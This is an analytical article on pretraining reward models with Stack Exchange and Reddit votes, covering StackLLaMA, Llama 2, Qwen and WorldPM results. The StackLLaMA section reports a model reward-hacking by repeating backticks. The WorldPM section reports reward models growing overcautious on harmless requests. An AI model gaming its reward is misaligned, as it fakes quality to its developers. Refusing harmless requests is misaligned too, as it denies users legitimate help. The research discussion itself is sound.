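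Bai and colleagues also used popular Stack Exchange answers in context distillation. Anthropic's researchers had written a long prompt containing sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. Bai and colleagues placed this prompt before a large number of texts, half from ordinary training data and half from Stack Exchange, with each Stack Exchange question presented as a user's message and a top-rated answer as the assistant's reply. They recorded the 52-billion-parameter model's predictions for each next token, then trained models to make the same predictions without the prompt. RLHF began from these models. Votes helped to select the texts, but the models learned to match the prompted model's predictions rather than copy the answers directly.

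In a separate test, Bai and colleagues compared the probabilities that models gave to popular and unpopular answers on Stack Overflow. Models trained with RLHF favoured the popular answers by a wider margin than an ordinary language model trained on code, although they were worse at predicting the text of both kinds of answer. The researchers took the wider margin as a sign that RLHF had made the models better at telling good answers from bad. But the preference models used for RLHF had been trained on Stack Exchange votes, so the result is not independent evidence of that improvement.

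### Qwen and later developers

Alibaba's Qwen team adopted preference-model pretraining, under that name, in the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023). The team first trained its reward model on a large set of comparisons, then fine-tuned it on comparisons of Qwen's responses, which annotators had scored under written guidelines. Unlike Bai and colleagues, the team reported the model's accuracy after each step.

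| Test comparisons | After PMP | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen helpfulness, responses from models without RLHF | 62.7% | 74.8% |
| Qwen helpfulness, with responses from RLHF models | 61.6% | 69.7% |
| Anthropic helpfulness, base set | 76.5% | 74.0% |
| Anthropic helpfulness, online set | 65.4% | 64.6% |
| OpenAI summaries | 69.6% | 70.0% |
| Stanford's Reddit comments | 60.1% | 60.1% |
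| OpenAI's PRM800K (steps in mathematical solutions) | 70.6% | 70.5% |

Fine-tuning added 12 and 8 points on Qwen's own comparisons and changed little elsewhere. The Qwen team concluded that the model after PMP generalised well to unfamiliar data, but its low scores on Qwen's own responses show how much the purpose-made comparisons still mattered. The table has no result for a model that skipped PMP, so it can't show whether the stage improved the final reward model.

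The Qwen report also doesn't name the source of its PMP data, and the results give some reason to doubt that it was mainly forum votes. Before any fine-tuning, the model scored 76.5% on Anthropic's base set, slightly above the 74% that Bai and colleagues reported for their own preference model on their base data. The two test sets may not match exactly, but 76.5% would be surprisingly high for a model trained only on votes. Anthropic had published its helpfulness comparisons, and the Qwen team may have included some of them. On Stanford's Reddit comments, where the labels do come from votes, the model scored only 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

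Later developers kept the two-stage structure but mostly described other data. The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company 01.AI, cites both Bai and colleagues and the Qwen report, and also calls the first stage PMP. 01.AI used public preference datasets, and the report does not mention forum votes. The company trained a separate reward model on each dataset and kept only the datasets that produced good results on its internal tests. This checks the data more directly than choosing forums by reputation, as Askell and colleagues did, but it makes the outcome depend on those tests.

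The Canadian company Cohere describes a similar sequence in *Command A* (2025) without using the name. It trained a reward model on about 4 million lower-quality examples, which several existing reward models had relabelled, and then on about 350,000 better ones. Cohere split the training this way because its reward models memorised their data, and their performance collapsed when they were trained on the same examples twice. A large first stage provides more data without repeating examples. Relabelling by other models can also correct poor labels, although those models may share the same mistakes.

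In its first stage, *GRAM* (2025) trains a reward model to generate two responses to a request, without labels for which is better. The model learns to choose between them only during fine-tuning. If the first stage prepares the model well enough to compare responses, developers don't need votes for it.

Forum votes also rate old human-written answers, so even a large number of them can't keep a reward model up to date as the language model's answers change. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), which compares its own preference data with public collections including a Stack Exchange dataset, explains that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when those answers change. Meta therefore collected new comparisons, using its latest models, before each round of training. Forum votes can still prepare a reward model for training on such comparisons.

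In 2025, Wang and colleagues on the Qwen team returned to forum votes, using them for preference-model pretraining on a larger scale. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) uses their 72-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on 100,000 further pairs, as one of its comparison reward models and describes it as state of the art.

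## Open Stack Exchange preference datasets and the models trained on them

Anthropic never published the Reddit pairs it used for preference-model pretraining, as Stanford pointed out when it released its own set. Researchers elsewhere had to build their pairs from public posts, and in 2023 anyone could download millions of pairs labelled by votes. The models trained on these pairs show how the method works outside Anthropic and some of the ways it fails.

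### The datasets

Hugging Face compiled the largest collection, stack-exchange-preferences, which it says contains over 10 million instructions. The dataset stores questions with their answers, votes and acceptance marks. Leandro von Werra of Hugging Face turned it into StackExchange Paired. According to the company, von Werra converted the posts from HTML to Markdown (a plain-text formatting notation), put the better-rated answer of each pair first, and shuffled the pairs.

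The pairs don't include the votes they were based on. *stack-exchange-sample10000*, a sample of 10,000 rows in the same format, has columns for the question's number, text, date and metadata and for the two answers, but none for votes. A developer who wants to drop pairs with similar vote counts, or give more weight to pairs with a large gap, has to go back to the original collection. Many probably don't, because the pairs are so convenient. PyTorch's *stack_exchange_paired_dataset*, for example, loads them with one command in torchtune, a library for fine-tuning language models.

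Stanford's Reddit dataset, SHP, is much smaller but keeps both comments' scores and posting times. Stanford took posts from 18 forums, starting with the 1,000 highest-scoring in each and searching for similar ones. It left out edited posts and comments by moderators or the person who had asked, and kept a pair only if the higher-scoring comment was posted later. More than half of the pairs come from four forums: engineering, cooking, baking, and one where people invite others to change their minds.

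Stanford NLP's *SHP-2* adds Stack Exchange and many more Reddit forums. Its Stack Exchange data excludes answers with a score of zero but keeps those with negative scores, on the reasoning that a downvoted answer there is more likely to be wrong than abusive. Pairs that include these answers give a preference model examples of bad answers, which the filter on the Reddit data removes, but they also make the dataset's score ratio useless in some cases.

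| | StackExchange Paired | SHP | SHP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 10 to 100 million | 385,563 | 1 to 10 million |
| Source | Stack Exchange | 18 Reddit forums | 70 Reddit forums, 59 Stack Exchange sites |
| Scores kept | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lowest score for a question | None stated | 10 | 10 on Reddit, 5 on Stack Exchange |
| Lowest score for an answer | None stated | 2 | 2 on Reddit; anything but 0 on Stack Exchange |
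| Licence | None stated | None; cites Reddit's terms | Reddit's terms; CC BY-SA for Stack Exchange |

Stanford chose sites where it expected people to value answers for their helpfulness, but some of the choices are odd. The Stack Exchange half includes Code Golf, where people compete to write the shortest program that does a job, so a winning answer may be close to unreadable.

Even on an ordinary site, the preference label can be hard to defend. In one pair from the Academia site, someone who reviewed a paper anonymously wants to know what to say if the author asks about it. An answer with 2 votes says that the reviewer may tell the truth if they wish. The preferred answer, with 5 votes, is a good story about how the physicist Howard Percy Robertson refereed a paper by Einstein and never admitted it, but it doesn't tell the reviewer what to say.

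Stanford also trained two preference models on SHP together with Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. The larger, SteamSHP-XL, has 3 billion parameters and picked the preferred answer in 72.8% of test pairs. A version a quarter of the size reached 72.0%, so size made little difference in this range. For a model trained on SHP alone, Stanford reports accuracies from 65% to 80% on individual forums. It warns that a model trained on one forum will do poorly on an unrelated one, so some of what such a model learns must be preferences specific to that forum.

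### StackLLaMA

*StackLlama* (Beeching, Belkada and colleagues, 2023) is a guide to running RLHF from start to finish with StackExchange Paired. The Hugging Face team started with LLaMA 7B, the smallest version of Meta's model.

The first obstacle was memory. Hugging Face explains that ordinary training needs about 10 bytes per parameter (2 for the parameter and 8 for the training algorithm's records), or 70 GB for this model before it processes any text. The team instead stored the original parameters in one byte each, froze them, and trained only small layers added on top. This technique, low-rank adaptation, needs roughly 10 GB for the same model.

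The team first trained LLaMA for a few thousand steps to predict Stack Exchange text. They joined questions and answers end to end and cut the result into equal chunks, so the model learned to predict the questions as well as the answers. They then trained a preference model with the pairwise loss on 100,000 pairs, at most 1% of those available, and kept another 50,000 for testing.

For the reinforcement learning, the team used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), with a frozen copy of the language model as the reference for the usual penalty. The reward for an answer was

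preference-model score − β × ln(P_trained / P_reference)

where P_trained and P_reference are the probabilities that the two models give to the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the trained model's answers, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. Suppose the model has become 100 times as likely as the reference to write a certain answer. With β at 0.2 the penalty is about 0.92, so the change pays only if the answer scores at least that much above the alternatives.

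The penalty did not always work. Beeching and colleagues sometimes saw the reward jump, and when they read the answers, they found mostly three backticks repeated over and over, the Markdown marker for the start or end of a code block. The preference model had learned that answers with code usually beat answers without it, so repeating the marker was an easy way for the language model to raise its reward.

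The votes did not cause this problem, since programmers have good reason to prefer an answer with working code. But people rarely post pages of backticks, and the site would probably delete such a post before it reached the data dump, so the preference model's training data contained few pairs, if any, in which such an answer lost. More pairs of the same kind would not have helped much, but a few examples of the language model's own bad answers might have.

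Beeching and colleagues say the problem was fairly rare and the penalty should generally prevent it. They also say the published model followed many experiments and failed runs. A developer who copies the recipe should expect to read a lot of output, because the reward can rise when the model adds backticks as well as when its answers improve.

The guide leaves comparison with other models as the next step for anyone with a real use in mind, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning improved on the supervised model. Hugging Face's model card, *Llama-se-rl-peft*, describes the finished model as a demonstration that a model can aim for answers that Stack Exchange users would rate highly. It warns that the answers may be wrong and that some may copy the training data word for word.

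### A small programming assistant

Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for question answering in programming domain using public community scoring*, tried two ways of turning votes into a reward and got a usable result from only one. They used the 125-million-parameter version of GPT Neo, an open language model. Their data came from Stack Overflow questions about using Python's programming interfaces. They removed every post that contained a block of code because they had no good way to grade generated code. This left 6,946 training examples, which are not typical of a programming site.

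Their first preference model predicted a number for each answer. To calculate that number, they divided the answer's votes by the number of answers to the question, to allow for popular pages, then clipped extreme values and rescaled the rest. Before clipping and rescaling, an answer with 12 votes would have a value of 2.4 on a page with five answers and 6 on a page with two. The other model used the pairwise loss, with labels from a version of Askell and colleagues' logarithmic score that rounds up. They compared each answer only with the best one on its page, which gave 1,804 pairs.

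Most questions had only one answer, so Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk had their fine-tuned language model write 6,872 more. Most of these generated answers were uninformative or wrong, so the first preference model learned to score them around −0.5, and the pairwise model learned to rank them below the human answers. This is an easy way to keep questions that other developers discard, and it trains the preference model on some of the bad machine-written answers that StackLLaMA's preference model lacked.

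The new pairs also make the test easier. If all of them went into training, almost four in five training pairs compare human writing with text from GPT Neo, a very small language model. The pairwise model was 95% accurate on held-out data, far above the 72.8% of SteamSHP-XL, but much of that probably came from recognising GPT Neo's writing. The other model's 93% means even less, because it counts any prediction with the right sign as correct.

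PPO ran smoothly with the first preference model, and the average reward rose. But training never settled with the pairwise model, and the language model began to repeat words and write incoherent sentences. This result does not fit the usual advice, as Hugging Face recommends learning from rankings because it works better in practice.

Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk don't identify the cause, but the scale of the scores may have contributed. On the untrained model's answers, the pairwise scores varied about ten times as much as the others. The pairwise loss doesn't limit that spread, and a larger reward can overwhelm the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Meta had the same problem with *Llama 2* and addressed it by shifting and rescaling the scores before PPO, which it found important for stability. The failure may therefore be weak evidence against rankings themselves.

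The successful run produced small gains. The table gives the first preference model's reward, both as an average and for the best of ten answers, and ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the one on Stack Overflow.

| Language model | Average reward | Best of ten | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters, untrained on the site | −0.15 | 0.27 | 0.182 |
| The same after supervised tuning | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.190 |
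| The same after supervised tuning and PPO | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.188 |
| 2.7 billion parameters, untrained on the site | −0.11 | 0.32 | 0.191 |

Most of the improvement came from supervised tuning. PPO raised the average reward, which it is trained to maximize, a little further, but the best of ten answers did not improve and ROUGE-1 fell slightly. The pairwise model's average score also rose, from about −0.02 to 0.40. This is somewhat better evidence of improvement because PPO had not used those scores in this run, though both preference models had learned from the same site. Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk present the small model as comparable with one twenty times its size, but the larger model had not been trained on Stack Overflow answers of this kind, and the small model was already comparable after supervised tuning alone.

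They also read the answers to 100 questions and marked each one as useful or not. They then tested each measure of quality by checking how near the top it ranked a useful answer among ten, with 1 as the best possible score. On answers from the PPO model, the first preference model scored 0.43 and ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with a human-written answer, scored 0.41. On answers from the supervised model, the preference model scored 0.39 and ROUGE-1 scored 0.45. The preference model, which was trained on votes, therefore did about as well as counting shared words, but it also works on new questions that nobody has answered yet.

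They did not report what share of each model's answers they marked as useful, which would have been the most direct test of whether training on votes helped.

### Stack Exchange pairs in Llama 2

Meta had far more of its own comparisons to work with but still kept the public datasets, including Stack Exchange. For the helpfulness preference model in *Llama 2*, half the training data came from Meta's own helpfulness comparisons. The other half combined its safety comparisons with the public datasets, so Stack Exchange could supply only part of that half. The separate safety model was trained on 90% safety data and 10% helpfulness data, some of it public. The helpfulness data helped most on pairs where both answers were safe.

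Meta kept the public data because its experiments showed no harm from it. It hoped the variety would help the preference model generalise and make that model harder for the language model to exploit. Finding no harm is a weaker result than measuring a benefit, and this result covers the public datasets as a group, so it doesn't show whether the Stack Exchange pairs were useful.

Meta also trained a separate preference model on a range of public datasets and used it to check whether the language model had learned to raise only the scores from Meta's own preference models. If it had, the two sets of scores should have diverged, but Meta did not see this. The check was not fully independent, because Meta had also trained its own preference models partly on public data, but it's a sensible use for comparisons that aren't good enough to be the main training signal.

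Meta then compared its helpfulness model with others, including SteamSHP-XL. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each model's choice matched the label. The Open Assistant model comes from a volunteer project to build an open chatbot. GPT-4 was prompted to choose the better of two answers.

| Preference model | Meta helpfulness | Meta safety | Anthropic harmlessness | Reddit votes (SHP) |
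|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteamSHP-XL | 52.8 | 43.8 | 34.2 | 75.7 |
| Open Assistant | 53.8 | 53.4 | 68.4 | 55.0 |
| GPT-4 | 58.6 | 58.1 | not tested | not tested |
| Meta's helpfulness model | 63.2 | 62.8 | 71.0 | 80.0 |

SteamSHP-XL predicted Reddit votes well but was barely better than guessing on Meta's helpfulness pairs. Training on votes doesn't fully explain the low score, since the Open Assistant model did almost as badly and Meta's own model only reached 63%. For these pairs, raters chose between two answers from similar versions of Llama 2, and many of the choices were close.

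On the harmlessness pairs, SteamSHP-XL disagreed with the label about two thirds of the time, so reversing its choices would have been more accurate. Stanford had warned against using SHP to reduce harm because the dataset left out forums with the toxic content that a model would need to learn from. When someone asks for help with something dangerous, safety raters often reject the more helpful answer.

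### Why developers turned to other comparisons

GPT-4 beat both public preference models on Meta's test without special training for it, which made it attractive as a source of labels. A developer can generate two answers to any request and have a strong model choose between them, without waiting for forum votes or paying a rater. Cohere's relabelling uses the same idea. The labels are only as good as the model, however, and GPT-4 agreed with Meta's raters only 58.6% of the time.

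Other developers paid for better human judgments and used far fewer of them. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* contains about 10,000 comparisons, at most a thousandth as many as StackExchange Paired. For each, a person recorded which response was better, how much better on a three-point scale, and why. NVIDIA used the dataset to train a preference model with 70 billion parameters, which took first place on RewardBench, a standard test of preference models, in October 2024. The result shows that a developer with a strong language model can build a leading preference model without millions of comparisons. It doesn't isolate the value of the labels, because the preference model's size and the quality of the Llama model it started from must have helped too.

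The strength ratings matter because close pairs are hard to learn from. Meta collected similar ratings for *Llama 2*, and its helpfulness model matched raters' choices on 80.7% of pairs where they called one response significantly better, but only 54.7% where they saw little difference or were unsure. The vote gap between two answers is a poor substitute for such a rating because it also depends on traffic.

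The subject matter of forum votes also limited their value. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a set of human comparisons across many tasks and languages, classes the Stack Exchange and Reddit collections as earlier data for specific domains. It argues that developers need preference data most where they can't easily check whether a response is correct, as with the plot or pace of a story. Stack Exchange is strongest in subjects such as programming and mathematics, where developers can often run the program or check the answer, and such a direct check is better evidence than votes or raters.

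Licences gave companies another reason to look elsewhere. Hugging Face's *Llama-se-rm-peft*, the card for StackLLaMA's preference model, notes that Stack Exchange releases its text under CC BY-SA 4.0, which requires people who reuse the text to credit its authors and to share adapted versions on the same terms. That credit is hard to give when a model reproduces a memorised answer, and the card calls for more research on tracing such copies to their source. Reddit was stricter, and by July 2023 its terms granted no right to train AI models on users' posts without the rights holders' permission. *HelpSteer2-Preference* uses CC BY 4.0, which requires credit but lets companies choose their own terms for what they build.

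Stack Overflow's *Who watches the watchers* (2025) describes how researchers at Prosus, the company's owner, set out to build a programming model from the public dumps of Stack Overflow and several technical Stack Exchange sites. They used only selected questions and answers.

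## Scaling to fifteen million Stack Exchange pairs

The open models of 2023 used only a small part of the available votes. In May 2025, Wang and colleagues trained preference models on about 15 million pairs, as many as they could build from Stack Exchange. They wanted to know whether preference models keep improving with more data, as language models do, and called the project World Preference Modeling (WorldPM).

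For language models, the loss on unseen text follows a power law, in which each doubling of the training data cuts the loss by roughly the same percentage. If one doubling cuts the loss by 5%, four doublings cut it by about 19%. Askell and colleagues hadn't studied how the benefit of votes grows with the number of votes.

### What the tests measure

Each test measures how often a preference model scores the better of two answers higher. The tests differ in how they define the better answer, and Wang and colleagues sort most of them into three kinds.

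Adversarial tests use bad answers that look good. The "chat hard" part of RewardBench pairs a sound answer with a subtly flawed one. In the chat part of another benchmark, RM-Bench, the worse answer contains a deliberately inserted factual error. OffsetBias uses well-written replies that are off topic or wrong.

Objective tests have an answer key. The PPE benchmark takes problems from five existing tests, which cover general knowledge, graduate-level science, mathematics, short Python programs, and following instructions in ways a program can check. It pairs a language model's correct answer with an incorrect one. RM-Bench also has sections on mathematics and code.

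Subjective tests rely on somebody's opinion. PPE's human section comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 used trained annotators with written guidelines. RMB, another benchmark, used GPT-4 as its main judge, and people checked the results.

RewardBench, the most widely quoted of these, also covers ordinary chat, safety, and reasoning about mathematics and code. Its overall score is only a rough guide. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 open preference models and found that a rise from about 80 to over 90 on RewardBench didn't reliably correspond to better results on newer tests.

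### Stack Exchange against Reddit and Quora

To choose a source for the large run, Wang and colleagues built 800,000 pairs from each of Stack Exchange, Reddit and the general question-and-answer site Quora, and trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each set. They also tried pairs from Mathematics Stack Exchange alone. The table gives each model's accuracy in percent. The last column shows ArmoRM, an established open preference model of similar size.

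| Test | Stack Exchange | Mathematics only | Reddit | Quora | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 84.4 | 83.3 | 77.0 | 69.0 | 89.8 |
| RM-Bench | 72.5 | 75.0 | 60.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |
| RMB | 76.7 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 66.1 | 72.3 |
| PPE, objective | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 64.3 |
| PPE, human | 62.8 | 62.9 | 55.1 | 60.2 | 60.2 |

Stack Exchange beat the other forums on all five tests and ArmoRM on two of them. The mathematics questions did nearly as well as the full mixture, even on tests of general chat.

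Several of these benchmarks test programming and mathematics, so Wang and colleagues go too far in describing Stack Exchange as entirely outside the benchmarks' subject matter. But a better comparison in the same study supports their main point. A model trained only on Stack Exchange sites other than Stack Overflow and Mathematics scored 85.7 on RewardBench, against 83.3 for each of those two, so the advantage over Reddit and Quora doesn't depend on technical subjects. The researchers credit Stack Exchange's stricter moderation, which is plausible, though they didn't test it separately from other differences between the sites.

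### From 1.5 to 72 billion parameters

For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. They trained each one for a single pass over about 30 billion tokens of text.

Wang and colleagues say that they followed Askell and colleagues in using binary data, but Askell and colleagues used that term for comparisons with GOOD and BAD labels. They called plain pairs of answers, like WorldPM's, ranked data, and found that it transferred less well. Wang and colleagues also trained with the pairwise loss alone, without the language-modelling term that had helped in the earlier study. Adding the labels and the language-modelling term might improve WorldPM.

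The group did change the batch size, the number of pairs a model processes before each update. Larger batches, up to 40,000 pairs, gave better results, but every run had the same number of updates, so larger batches also used more data. Liu and colleagues later adopted WorldPM's batch size of about 10,000 for their own preference models, which cut training computation by about 35% without changing final accuracy.

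The loss on the adversarial tests fell along a power law for all three sizes. Wang and colleagues suggest that too little training data may be part of the reason preference models favor polished but wrong answers.

Results on the objective tests depended much more on model size. The smallest model didn't improve on any of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on Python programs and checkable instructions but got worse on harder tests, including graduate-level science. The largest improved on all six subjects. The researchers call this an emergent ability, but a simpler explanation may be that a vote marks one physics answer as better without giving a reason, so a model can learn to prefer correct physics only if it has already learned enough physics to tell the answers apart.

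The largest model's training loss also dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs, which the researchers call a moment of epiphany. They suggest that the model had found a more general way to represent preferences. A single run is weak evidence for this, and later results give it little support. When they fine-tuned versions of the model saved after 5, 10 and 15 million pairs, the 5 million version already showed most of the benefit.

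Safety results were mixed. The two larger models exceeded 90% on RewardBench's safety section and then levelled off. Late in training, the models got worse on harmless requests that sound dangerous, which the researchers describe as growing caution. This is surprising for models trained on Stack Exchange, where people who don't want to answer a question usually skip it rather than post a refusal.

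Doubling the data again would be hard, because Wang and colleagues had already gathered all the Stack Exchange data they could, and users now post few new questions. They propose using other forums and social media, but their comparison suggests that votes from those sites would be less useful without some filtering.

### Why subjective scores stayed flat

Training on more vote-based pairs didn't lower the loss on the subjective tests at any model size, and sometimes raised it. The smallest model did worse than the others, while the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models were about equal. The pairwise loss also grows when a model becomes more confident in its existing mistakes, so it can rise without the model making more wrong choices.

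Qwen's *WorldPM-72B*, the model card for the largest version, attributes the result to averaging over the many qualities people judge in an answer. A model can improve on some of these and move away from a test's preferences on others. Length is the clearest example. After a statistical correction for length and formatting, the largest model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on most of the subjective tests, though more training data still didn't help.

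Some of the test labels are also wrong. The question in one Chatbot Arena example is whether a + c must divide b + d whenever a divides b and c divides d. The visitor preferred an answer that claims to prove this, but it is false, since 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9 but 5 doesn't divide 13. WorldPM scored the refutation 0.76 and the false proof −1.84. Wang and colleagues chose this example by hand, so it shows that such errors exist but not how common they are.

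The outcome also depends on the judge's criteria. In another experiment, WorldPM chose the best of 256 answers that a language model had written to each request, and a second language model judged the choices. On the Arena Hard benchmark, where the judge's instructions are to value helpful, relevant and concise answers, results improved until about 10 million training pairs. On Alpaca Eval, where the instructions are only to pick the best answer from a human perspective, the 72-billion-parameter model did best after 600,000 pairs. A model can therefore improve in ways that a flat subjective score doesn't show, but the flat score is still a problem for a developer whose users have the same preferences as the judge.

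### What fine-tuning adds

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned models on three smaller datasets, both with and without first training them on votes. They describe all three datasets as human preference data, though Liu and colleagues classify one of them, UltraFeedback, as labelled by language models. The table gives average accuracy on PPE's five objective tests, corrected for length and formatting.

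| Fine-tuning data | 7B, no votes | 7B, votes first | 72B, no votes | 72B, votes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 pairs | 64.4 | 65.2 | 65.5 | 70.8 |
| UltraFeedback, about 100,000 | 64.2 | 65.4 | 68.0 | 71.6 |
| RLHFlow, about 800,000 | 68.3 | 69.4 | 73.5 | 74.8 |

The study's fine-tuning tables report gains as relative percentages, which look larger than the changes in percentage points. For example, after fine-tuning on HelpSteer2, the largest model's accuracy on RM-Bench code rose from 60.75% to 69.30%. The table lists this increase of 8.55 percentage points as a gain of 14.08%.

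For the 72-billion-parameter model, the votes raised the average score by 5.3 points when followed by 7,000 comparisons, and by 1.3 points when followed by 800,000. The model trained on votes and HelpSteer2 beat the one trained only on UltraFeedback, so adding the votes helped more than using fourteen times as much later data. But 800,000 better comparisons without votes beat either of the smaller sets with votes. The small model gained only about a point from the votes in each case.

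The votes also helped somewhat with human preference. On the Chatbot Arena test, they raised the largest model's score by about 1.9 points when it was fine-tuned on HelpSteer2 and 0.8 when it was fine-tuned on RLHFlow. Votes can therefore help with subjective judgments after fine-tuning, even though adding more votes alone didn't.

Fine-tuning could also erase some of what WorldPM had learned from the votes. Before fine-tuning, WorldPM scored about 90% on RM-Bench's planted errors. Afterwards, the 72-billion-parameter versions scored between 79% and 85%. With the largest fine-tuning set, starting from WorldPM slightly reduced accuracy on RM-Bench's chat, mathematics and harmful-request tests. A developer who mainly wants to catch polished mistakes therefore has reason to test the model before and after fine-tuning.

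### Results in reinforcement learning

A better preference model is useful for RLHF only if it produces a better language model. Wang and colleagues trained two 72-billion-parameter preference models on Alibaba's private comparisons, only one of which started from WorldPM, and used each to train QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter language model. The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to each request and makes those scoring above the group's average more likely.

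The version that used WorldPM did better on every benchmark. On the private tests, its score rose from 56.6 to 64.5 for code, from 73.5 to 78.1 for creative writing, and from 61.2 to 66.2 for following instructions. Mathematics gained 2.3 points and open questions 1.1. The study's headline gain of 4% to 8% excludes these two smaller gains and is measured in points, unlike the percentages for fine-tuning. Scores on public benchmarks rose less, by 2.1 points on Arena Hard and almost nothing on Alpaca Eval.

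This is the best evidence in the study that votes help an assistant, because the two runs differed only in whether the preference model had started from WorldPM. But the private benchmarks follow Arena Hard's method, in which a language model compares answers, and the study gives no margin of error, so it's unclear how much of the smaller gains would recur in a second run.

In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University used the version of WorldPM fine-tuned on UltraFeedback as the reward for training four other language models. For all four, it led to a higher average score over 20 benchmarks than the other four conventional preference models did, though not always by much. Llama 3.1 8B's average rose from 47.4 before training to 49.6 with WorldPM, compared with 49.4 with a preference model of 27 billion parameters.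 WorldPM was more than twice the size of any of the others, so the Stack Exchange votes may not explain its lead.

The same researchers' model, POLAR, did better still with only 7 billion parameters, reaching 56.3 with Llama 3.1 8B. It was trained without votes, on pairs of answers from many language models, to tell whether the same model had written both. The test favoured POLAR, which could compare each new answer with a reference answer during reinforcement learning. Three of the researchers had also worked on WorldPM, so they had no obvious reason to make WorldPM look bad.

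One of their control experiments makes WorldPM's size look less important. A conventional preference model with 7 billion parameters, trained on POLAR's human rankings but without preference pretraining or reference answers, raised the average score of the language model InternLM3 8B from 56.5 to 59.7. WorldPM raised it to 60.5. POLAR's human rankings may have been better than UltraFeedback's labels, but a developer who can collect good rankings may not gain much from a huge model trained on votes.

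### Close votes and wide margins

Many Stack Exchange pairs differ by only one or two votes. Wang and colleagues found no important difference between models trained on these pairs and models trained on pairs with larger gaps. They divided the pairs into groups with gaps of 1–2, 3–5, 6–10 and at least 11 votes, and trained a model on each group.

The average over the five tests supports them, since it ranges only from 70.3 to 71.3. But two of the tests show opposite trends. On RewardBench, pairs with the smallest gaps gave 79.9, while the other groups gave 84.2 to 85.5. On RM-Bench, the smallest gaps gave the best result, 75.2, and the widest gave the worst, 71.1. A developer who used only one of these tests would therefore decide whether to keep close pairs based on which test they chose.

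Random errors can leave a preference model's rankings mostly intact. Suppose 70% of readers would prefer the first of two answers, but chance reverses 30% of the labels. The first answer then wins 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, of comparisons. The model should become less confident, but with enough data it should still rank the first answer higher, and accuracy tests only check the ranking. This holds as long as the errors are random and affect fewer than half of the labels. Votes that consistently favour something other than helpfulness can still distort the rankings.

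Pairs with wide vote gaps are not necessarily cleaner, either. The groups are based on differences rather than ratios, so a pair with 102 and 100 votes falls into the same group as a pair with 2 and 0. The experiment gives developers good reason not to discard all close pairs, but it is weaker evidence for how to weight them.

### Pairs that another preference model rejects

Wang and colleagues began by assuming that forum votes were noisy, so they scored both answers in each pair with an existing 72-billion-parameter preference model from Qwen. They removed the pair if the answer with fewer votes scored higher.

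Filtering the Quora data raised the RewardBench score from 69.0 to 85.4, slightly above unfiltered Stack Exchange. Filtering Stack Exchange raised the score only from 84.4 to 84.9, although accuracy on PPE's objective tests rose two points. On 2 million Stack Exchange pairs, filtering with two preference models together raised objective accuracy from 63.2% to 65.5%. The filter models themselves scored 70.5% and 72.8%.

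Next, the researchers trained models only on the pairs that the filter had removed, keeping the original labels. The results were nearly the reverse of the usual ones. Training on the pairs that the filter had rejected most strongly gave 15.8% accuracy on RewardBench, so reversing every choice the model made would have given 84.2%. The researchers concluded that these pairs reflect real human preferences that conflict with the filter's, and that developers should not treat them as noise.

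The experiment can't support that conclusion, because random labels would give a similar result. If a coin toss had decided the winner of every pair, about half of the labels would still agree with the filter. Keeping only the other half would leave labels that all favour the answer the filter ranked lower. A model trained on those pairs would learn the reverse of the filter's ranking and do badly on the benchmarks.

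A better test would be to have people judge a sample of the rejected pairs without seeing the votes. If they usually chose the answer with more votes, the preference would be real. For programming questions, researchers could also run the code.

A label can reflect a real preference and still be wrong for the developer's purpose. Readers may prefer a joke or a quick fix, but a developer who wants correct answers should not train a model to prefer them. The model trained on the most strongly rejected pairs chose the correct answer in only 35% of PPE's objective tests, so the labels were mostly backwards for judging correctness.

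Results on other data favour treating such pairs as mislabelled. Liu and colleagues collected millions of public preference pairs from more than 40 sources and checked them using human annotators and language models. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve their initial model. Adding pairs that passed the check helped, and adding the rejected pairs with their labels reversed helped further. Training on the reversed pairs as well raised their best model's average score across seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

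Wang and colleagues' stronger argument against filtering is that it can replace voters' preferences with the filter's rankings. Quora's improvement may be an example. The filter keeps only pairs whose labels match its own ranking, so the votes may add little. That is acceptable if the filter's rankings reflect what the developer wants, but it would defeat the purpose of WorldPM, which is to learn what people prefer without assuming that an earlier model can already predict it.

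### Why votes can help as a first stage

Stack Exchange votes are a poor substitute for judgments of an assistant's answers. SteamSHP-XL, which was trained mostly on Reddit votes, did barely better than guessing on Meta's pairs, and Qwen recommends fine-tuning WorldPM before using it. But training on votes first clearly helped some models that were later trained on better comparisons.

The likely reason is that a model scoring an answer has to detect features, such as an error in a proof or a reply that misses the question, and also decide how much each one matters. Votes provide millions of examples for learning the features but may teach the wrong weights for an assistant. A few thousand good comparisons can correct the weights more easily than they can teach the features. This would explain why more votes didn't improve subjective scores directly but did provide a better starting point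 for fine-tuning, and why that benefit shrinks as the number of good comparisons grows.

Qwen offers a related explanation by comparing vote prediction with ordinary language-model training. A model must learn a great deal about language to predict the next word well, even though the task seems narrow. Similarly, a model that could predict 90% of vote results would need a broad understanding of what people prefer. The argument is reasonable, but it applies to almost any difficult prediction about text, so it doesn't show that votes are especially useful.

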